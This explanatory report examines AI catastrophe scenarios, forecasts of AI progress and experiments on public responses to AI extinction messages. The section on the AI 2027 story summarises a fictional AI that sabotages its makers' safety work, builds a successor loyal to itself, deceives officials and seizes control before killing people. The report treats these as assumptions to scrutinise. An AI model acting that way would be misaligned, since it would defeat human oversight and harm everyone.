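Kasirzadeh's argument has important gaps. She doesn't say how much damage a society can take before it reaches the critical threshold, so it would be hard to tell whether a real society was approaching it. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility increases overall, even though disruptions can also make people stronger, as when a bank improves its defences after a theft. She also needs to explain why the final collapse would be permanent. Pointing to the collapse of a government or a financial system isn't enough, because the research on survivors suggests that people might rebuild even after enormous losses.

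### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loss could become permanent without any collapse. Its starting point is that economies and governments need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Workers can strike and customers can shop elsewhere. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and even brutal regimes have needed farmers and soldiers.

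If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Households earn less from work and so have less influence over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion. No AI has to plot against anyone, and each decision may look sensible.

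Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. This could eventually lead to extinction, though by a very different route from those RAND studied.

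States funded by oil revenue are a partial test of the argument. Several Gulf monarchies use oil money to pay for generous public services while giving their citizens little political power, which looks like relative disempowerment. Norway also grew rich from oil but remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong. These examples suggest that political rights can outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers, but people would be wise to secure them beforehand. However, every oil state needs human officials and police, so none shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

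Governments have also restrained competition before. Laws against child labour applied to every factory in a country, so an owner who obeyed them didn't lose business to a local rival who employed children. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries compete with one another too, and that wealthy companies influence the laws meant to restrain them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. That may be true, but companies and voters would have many years to notice the effects and respond, unlike the victims of a sudden attack.

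*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is especially doubtful in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, electricity and investors, and the attacks and economic turmoil she describes could damage all three, perhaps enough to stop AI development. The assumption is more plausible in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, gradual disempowerment, because the economy keeps growing.

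Gradual scenarios are difficult to test because they lack a clear turning point. Benjamin Boudreaux and Moon have worked on a model of how AI could erode people's ability to make their own choices. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says this loss might feel like a convenience. People would still choose, but AI would have shaped all the options. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which Moon also worked on, derives three possible warning indicators from models of animal populations and ecosystems.

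Simpler economic indicators could also help. If AI took over most work and household spending fell far below 70% of US output, that would support an important step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If spending stayed near 70%, that would be evidence that governments could preserve people's buying power through redistribution, but not that people still controlled their governments.

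## AI 2027, a dated story of AI takeover

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI could overtake people and then kill them. It gives dates, sums of money and test scores that readers can compare with events, whereas scenarios of gradual disempowerment lack a clear turning point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

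### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its research, so that each system helps build the next.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents run errands and write code, but often fail |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI companies' research |
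| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 matches the best human programmers and works much faster |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company |

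The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and by the end of 2028 its factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with a single system, which is secretly loyal to neither country. In mid-2030 this system kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

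In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build models that reason in plain English, so that people can read their plans. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a small group of executives and officials controls the AI, and the United States dominates a new world government.

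In AI 2027, changing two votes on a committee of ten would turn one ending into the other. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and they warn readers not to treat it as a recommendation.

### How the authors built it

For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Such exercises can reveal decisions a writer has overlooked, but the players' choices can't show what a real president would do, just as Dark Winter's script couldn't show that people would riot.

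Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine. The main compromise in *AI 2027* was to tell a detailed story even though that particular story was unlikely. Adding details to a story can never make it more probable, and the conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging that it does.

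The authors also acknowledged that their evidence runs out in 2027. From then on, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described. In the story, the first superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best person at every mental task, follows nine months later in December. At a fifth of the speed, that would take 45 months, and superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2030.

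Kokotajlo's earlier work is one reason people took the project seriously. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, he anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. The AI Futures Project calls that scenario surprisingly successful while admitting that he got many things wrong. Its successes are some evidence of skill, but less than they seem, because many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers mainly remember those who did well.

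### What 65% of the pace means

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-year | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
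| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable | Broadly accurate |

A pace of 65% means that a year of the story takes about 18 months in reality. It does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true, or that AI is 65% as capable as predicted. Suppose AI 2027 predicted that some quantity would double every six months, making it 16 times as large after two years. At 65% of that pace, it would double about every nine months and be only about six times as large after two years.

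The percentage can also be used to revise the story's dates. In the story, AI rises rapidly to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which began about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves the start of the rise to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this calculation, then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected spending on computing power to grow more slowly.

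This method assumes that events are following the scenario at a different speed. Almost any shortfall could then be treated as a delay rather than as evidence against the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo do say that graders should first check whether events are heading in a different direction. That judgement depends on the qualitative predictions, most of which they considered on pace, though they acknowledge that some were easy. For example, they predicted that companies would use written documents to specify how an AI should behave, which companies were already doing.

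### How far can authors grade themselves?

AI Futures Project published the individual grades in a spreadsheet, which most forecasters don't do, but the overall figure depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. They averaged the scores by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

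Another choice was which curve to use for time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of programming task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The graph in the original story contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 66% as fast as the published curve but 104% as fast as a corrected curve from the same model. Both comparisons are accurate, but the forecast looks much better against the corrected curve.

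AI 2027 depends most on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, but uplift was also the hardest quantity to measure. After AI Futures Project had estimated uplift for early 2025, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate had been too high and wished it had better data. In a discussion of an outside check by the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the story's authors said uplift scored badly mainly because of this revised starting point. He added that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the grading.

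In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that progress was at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as their main figure. Some of the improvement over their earlier assessment may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the actual score had fallen well short.

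They also reported clear failures. In the story, China's government has begun to nationalise AI research and move computing power to a single site by mid-2026, but nothing similar seems to have happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how many people would regard AI as an important public issue, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. These errors matter because the race with China and the public's reaction drive the decisions in the second half of the story.

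An independent grader could still reach a different total from the same evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which examined a wider group of forecasters, also shows why good predictions about test scores don't settle when AI will match people at most work. Two people may expect the same scores but disagree about that date because one of them thinks the tests measure the wrong skills.

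### The argument over the timeline model

The story's date for a superhuman programmer came with a computer model. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He acknowledged that the authors had been open to criticism but argued that their model had serious faults. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, he mainly objected to the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

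An example shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length will next double in four months. It must double 11 times to reach about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work.

- If every doubling takes four months, this takes 44 months.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 27 months.

On the second curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24), so even an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, and that date is the same whether the AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. A model like this can give an early date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are.

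There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. A person who can manage a two-month project may need few new skills to manage a four-month one, and AI that speeds up research would also shorten later doublings. But neither point shows how quickly doubling times should shrink, and there was too little past data to settle the question. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match between the curves and past data. This objection is fair for a forecast about a changing process, but a model that fits past data poorly needs other evidence to support it.

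When the critique appeared, Lifland had already released an updated model that met some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. The team defended publishing an imperfect model by saying that it let outsiders see the reasoning and find the mistakes, as they did. By August 2026 the team itself was calling the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. They wrote that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would.

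They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The gain from AI is the uplift minus 1, so if AI makes programmers twice as fast, the uplift is 2 and the gain is 1. In a simple version of the new model, this gain doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, when a company could do without human programmers. The table applies Kokotajlo's estimates for the doubling time and the final level to three possible starting points in August 2026.

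| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Programming fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic | Autumn 2027 |

The starting point alone moves the date by about two and a half years. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, however, may overestimate their gains. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because models based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same answer. But he guessed the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says the authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

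### The year in the title

Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' best estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. The authors considered it the most likely single year, which is different from the median, the date by which they thought transformative AI as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

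According to AXRP, the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, the authors' medians were somewhat later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he distrusted the model.

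The authors did move their forecasts later during 2025, but the confusion made the change look larger than it was, and the press reported it as a delay to the apocalypse. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s for automated programming and 2034 for superintelligence. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the story to explain the difference. They are partly to blame for the misunderstanding because they put a year in the title and could expect more people to remember it than to read the footnotes.

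Since August 2026, the authors have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. This condition makes their forecasts clearer but harder to score. If a government slows development and the milestones arrive late, nobody will know with confidence whether the forecast was wrong.

### Which parts can events test?

| Part of the story | What could test it | Evidence by August 2026 |
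|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable | Test scores and time horizons | Somewhat slower than predicted, or on pace, depending on the measure |
| Companies earn and spend more | Published accounts and estimates | Revenue ahead, computing power mostly on pace in 2025 |
| AI speeds up AI research | Trials and staff surveys | Behind, with poor data |
| China centralises its AI research | Visible government action | No sign of it |
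| AI deceives its makers and takes over | Safety tests could support some of the steps | No test of the whole sequence |
| Everyone dies | Only the event itself | None |

Good results in the first rows make the last two only somewhat more credible. Suppose a reader gives the story's rapid progress a 50% chance, then raises this to 90% after two years of accurate predictions. If she thinks such progress would have a 5% chance of leading to extinction, her estimate of extinction by this route rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. With a 60% chance instead, it rises from 30% to 54%. The test scores don't help her choose between 5% and 60%. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raises a similar problem, that people can score claims about capability but have no agreed way to measure whether an AI shares its makers' goals.

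The takeover in AI 2027 is more carefully constructed than those in many similar stories. It meets all four of RAND's conditions for extinction, and the AI takes control before it kills anyone, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued an AI might. But these are all assumptions in the story, not findings.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged the scenario's last step, the biological attack, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the technology that gives an AI the power to kill everyone would also give people much better defences, so the attack is far from certain to succeed. He wanted individuals to have their own AI systems, loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion *Vitalik’s response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns how to make such systems.

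This reply is strong on personal AI but weaker on defences that need no loyal AI, such as filtered air in public buildings or stockpiles of protective masks, which people could have in place before 2030. The story's AI could prevent such measures once it controlled governments, so the argument depends on whether it could gain that control within about a year without enough people noticing.

### Who is missing from the story?

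Most of the characters work for OpenBrain, the White House or their Chinese equivalents. European leaders hold summits and complain, while countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East look on, aware that they matter less and less. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips the AI race depends on, appears mainly as a place that China might invade.

Workers also have little influence in the story. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. In both endings people lose their jobs in 2028, but AI advisers manage the change so well that those people are "happy to be replaced". Readers who have seen a town lose its main factory may doubt this. The story includes protests, angry voters and hostile hearings in Congress, but very little about strikes, lawsuits or local governments refusing to allow new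 data centres.

These omissions affect the story's plot as well as its fairness. In the race ending, most Americans support negotiations with China and the president ignores them. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps change the committee's vote. Public resistance is therefore one of the few things in the story that could save everyone, but AI 2027 never explains why it succeeds in one branch and fails in the other. A story about a few powerful people is easier to follow, and the authors may be right that a few people would make the main decisions. The authors invited readers to write rival versions, and one about a union, a court or the Taiwanese government could test that assumption.

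### Five futures instead of one

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) uses several stories that start from different assumptions. Its first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, dates from 2023, although GO-Science lists the publication year as 2025. GO-Science replaced it in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* because AI's capabilities, investment in AI and world politics had changed so much.

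The researchers began with six critical uncertainties. Those in the earlier set of scenarios included how capable the best systems would be, who would own them, how safe they would be and how people would use them. Six uncertainties with only two possible answers each would produce 64 combinations, so the researchers had to choose among them. The five new scenarios are called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They range from slow progress with less disruption than people expected to very rapid progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

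Civil servants can test a policy against all five futures. A plan to retrain office workers might suit a future in which AI spreads slowly but fail in one where AI takes over the new jobs before people finish retraining. If the plan fails in only one future, officials can look for a cheap way to cover that case. Testing against several futures is close to what the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended after planners had relied on a single worst case. GO-Science reports that departments have used the earlier scenarios widely, but this is its own account and does not show that any policy improved.

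A set of five scenarios is harder to score than a single one, because a wide enough range will include something close to whatever happens. Officials may also favour the middle scenario and ignore the extremes. *AI 2027* sets out one path in far more detail, which makes it better for finding out whether a particular view of AI is wrong. Several scenarios are more useful for deciding what a government should do before anyone knows which view is right.

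### Readers and political attention

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read the story, in their introduction to a podcast about the authors' later work. The American vice president, JD Vance, told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. The same argument persuades the committee in the race ending. The interview shows that the scenario reached a senior politician, but not that it changed his mind or any policy.

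Critics worried about how AI 2027 would affect its readers. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the darker scenarios as speculative fiction that distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Others feared that the story's dates would make people give up, or encourage governments to race harder. The article gives no evidence that the story had either effect.

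*AI 2027* also gave readers little to do, since it endorsed neither branch as a plan. In July 2026 the same team published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. Larsen told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. The plan offers the workable action that a fear appeal needs, but mainly to two governments, and an ordinary reader can only press one of them to take it.

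## Experiments on how people respond to AI extinction messages

Some critics of *AI 2027* worried that its readers would give up, or would lose interest in the harm AI does now. Since 2023, several researchers have tested such claims by showing people a message about AI and then asking them questions, but most of the evidence on frightening messages comes from health campaigns about dangers such as smoking and cancer.

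### Frightening messages about health

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined the results of 127 research articles covering 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

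Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a larger effect if they included a statement about efficacy, but they found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. Witte's model, in which people who see no way out deny the threat or give up, can accommodate this result because people may know a way out that the message doesn't mention. For example, a smoker who reads only about lung cancer already knows that quitting would reduce the risk.

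*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two parts of efficacy. A message can tell people that an action works (for example, that a vaccine prevents tetanus) or that they are able to take it (for example, that getting help will be easy). Across 158 comparisons, telling people that the action works made a clear difference, but telling them that they were able to take it did not.

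| What the message said about the recommended action | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| It may not work well | 17 | 0.23 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |

Even messages that cast doubt on the recommended action did not backfire on average, which is some evidence against the claim that doomism makes people passive. But the doubts in these experiments were much milder than the claim that nothing can save anyone. One message, for example, told women that examining their own breasts was a less effective way to detect cancer.

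The two reviews are not independent, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and Bigsby and Albarracín took most of their experiments from the earlier collection. Opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Others consider it unethical to frighten people, or doubt that laboratory results apply to real campaigns.

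The most serious objection is that few researchers measure what people do. In 2013, Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, small enough to be due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine if the information they saw included a fear appeal.

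### When only governments can reduce the danger

A person who fears AI can write to a politician, but the letter helps only if the politician supports a law, other politicians pass it, and the law works. She may be confident that she can write the letter and that a good law would make AI safer, yet doubt that her letter will affect the law. Health experiments rarely involve this kind of doubt, since someone who fears tetanus, for example, can go to a clinic.

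About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concern health. The category closest to AI extinction, messages about the environment or society, had an average effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons, while messages about cancer had an effect of 0.55. Messages about some personal dangers also had small effects, 0.10 for dental hygiene and 0.13 for driving, so these results don't show that fear works for personal dangers but fails for shared ones.

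A 1965 experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared threats to the listener, his family and the nation. The threat to the family persuaded people most, the threat to the nation had almost no effect, and the threat to the listener seemed to backfire. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so these differences may not be real. There is stronger evidence that fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. If this also applies to politics, a frightening message might get someone to sign a petition but not to campaign for years.

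It is also harder for AI campaigners to say honestly that their solutions would work. That assurance does the most to strengthen a health message, but it is the claim AI campaigners have the least evidence for. Doctors can tell people that a vaccine works because they have tested it, but nobody has tested whether a licensing system or a pause would prevent an AI takeover, and experts disagree about both.

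### Five responses that studies often merge

Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour when an experiment measured more than one of them, because the measures tended to rise and fall together. With a danger like extinction, however, it helps to separate five responses.

| Response | Example of a way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief | Ask how likely AI is to cause extinction this century |
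| Worry | Ask how often the person feels anxious about it |
| Policy support | Ask whether a government agency should regulate AI |
| Priority | Ask the person to rank AI against housing, health care and war |
| Action | Count who writes to a politician or gives money |

Someone could give extinction a 10% chance and feel no anxiety, or support regulation but vote based on food prices. A message can also affect these responses in opposite ways. For example, the gloomy climate message may have encouraged sharing but discouraged tree planting.

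### Do the messages change beliefs?

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested six articles and videos about AI on 500 American and Dutch adults. After seeing one of them, participants raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Georgiadis also asked them to list and rank possible causes of extinction, and about 40% moved AI up their list or added it.

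The second result is weaker than it looks, because Georgiadis counted each rise as an effect and each fall as no effect. If 20% of people had moved AI up and another 20% had moved it down by chance, Georgiadis would still have reported greater awareness among 20%. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem. But the study had no comparison group, and people who are asked the same question again just after watching a warning can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Georgiadis did not test how long the change lasted.

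Discussing the results, the Observatory added that more than 90% of people asked to name three likely causes of extinction did not mention AI or robots. Many participants had probably never considered the chance of AI causing human extinction before having to give a percentage in the survey, so their first answers may have been little more than guesses.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections for another 35. Of the roughly 180 people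 present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

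| How much people had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people who changed their minds, so it is not good evidence that experts found the argument weak. The audience was also unusual, since AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. However, people answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the researchers were not. Someone who answered 70% might think the actual chance of extinction is much lower because they expect governments to intervene.

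Like Georgiadis's study, this one had no comparison group or later survey. The speaker also co-authored the study, although the anonymous answers should have reduced any pressure to please him. Kestin and Soares point out that people also became more confident in their estimates, which they treat as a sign that the audience had genuinely updated its beliefs. Newcomers gained the most confidence, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour with one speaker.

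Neither study can show that anyone's estimate became more accurate. Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities after working through vivid scenarios, until the totals exceeded 100%. If the true chance is 2%, a message that raised estimates from 13.5% to 20.3% made its readers' beliefs less accurate, though a campaigner may call it effective.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

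In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that people should focus on the real harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Some critics also think that talk of extinction suits technology companies, because it directs attention to imagined future systems instead of the ones they sell. The claim that such talk lowers concern about present harm is called the distraction hypothesis.

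In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether messages about AI extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

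Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the headlines' effects on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If the distraction hypothesis is right, these effects should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
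|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood in the next ten years, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these figures could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear significant even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis.

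The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. That near miss alone is a poor reason to dismiss the fall, but Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every kind of outcome, found a slight rise instead. Its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate than their title.

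They describe their results as being about concern, but participants rated what AI could do, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. These ratings are closer to belief than to worry, because people can consider a harm likely and serious without worrying about it. Participants also gave the ratings immediately after reading a few headlines, and years of news about extinction might have a different effect.

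The experiments also can't show how institutions divide limited resources. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but if a foundation has $10 million for AI research, any money it spends on biased hiring software is unavailable for AI takeover. A minister who is equally worried about both may have time to pass only one law. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had already warned in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources in unproductive directions.

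To test this version of the hypothesis, researchers would have to examine grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' budgets before and after May 2023. Even then, the cause of any change would be hard to identify, because ChatGPT had appeared six months before the statement and drawn attention to every kind of AI risk. Alarm about extinction might also have increased total funding for AI safety, leaving more money for work on present harms even if their share had fallen.

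### Fearful and hopeful articles

A master's student at the University of Oxford, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, compared different ways of presenting the same danger. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One article covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version began with fear and moved on to hope.

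| Question | Effect of the articles |
|---|---|
| How high is the risk from AI? | The fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one regulates medicines? | All three raised support, with no clear difference between them |
| Should developers pause some AI work for six months? | The fearful article raised support most |
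| Do you intend to read or talk more about the risks? | The fearful and hopeful articles both had a small positive effect |

The fearful article raised the share of people who considered the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, but participants found it less credible, which partly offset its effect. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, but the difference from the other articles was small enough to be due to chance. An automated summary of Johanna's post nevertheless presents this result as a finding.

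People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that a message should explain why the recommended action works. But Johanna did not assign that belief at random, and people who already favour regulation may be more inclined to say it works. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

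The results still suggest that campaigners should match their tone to the policy. A pause means giving up some of AI's benefits for a while, so people may accept one only if they think the danger is severe. A regulator can seem reasonable even to people who are only slightly concerned. The results don't show how strong the support is, because Johanna's participants did not have to accept higher prices or slower medical research in return.

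### Jobs, children and extinction

Many people who say AI should be a priority don't put it near the top when they have to rank it against other problems. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. Voters could agree with the statement without deciding which other problems should matter less. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for limits on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The Seismic survey took place more than a year before the public alarm of September 2026.

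Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that might turn concern about AI into action. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 different sets of four messages and chose the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that was least likely to. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest.

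This method forces people to choose between messages, so they can't give every message a high rating. But it measures only the order of the messages. If everyone found a message about jobs slightly more persuasive than one about extinction, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two, whether it would get half the country to sign a petition or nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a control group that saw no message, so they can't show that any of the 18 messages would increase action.

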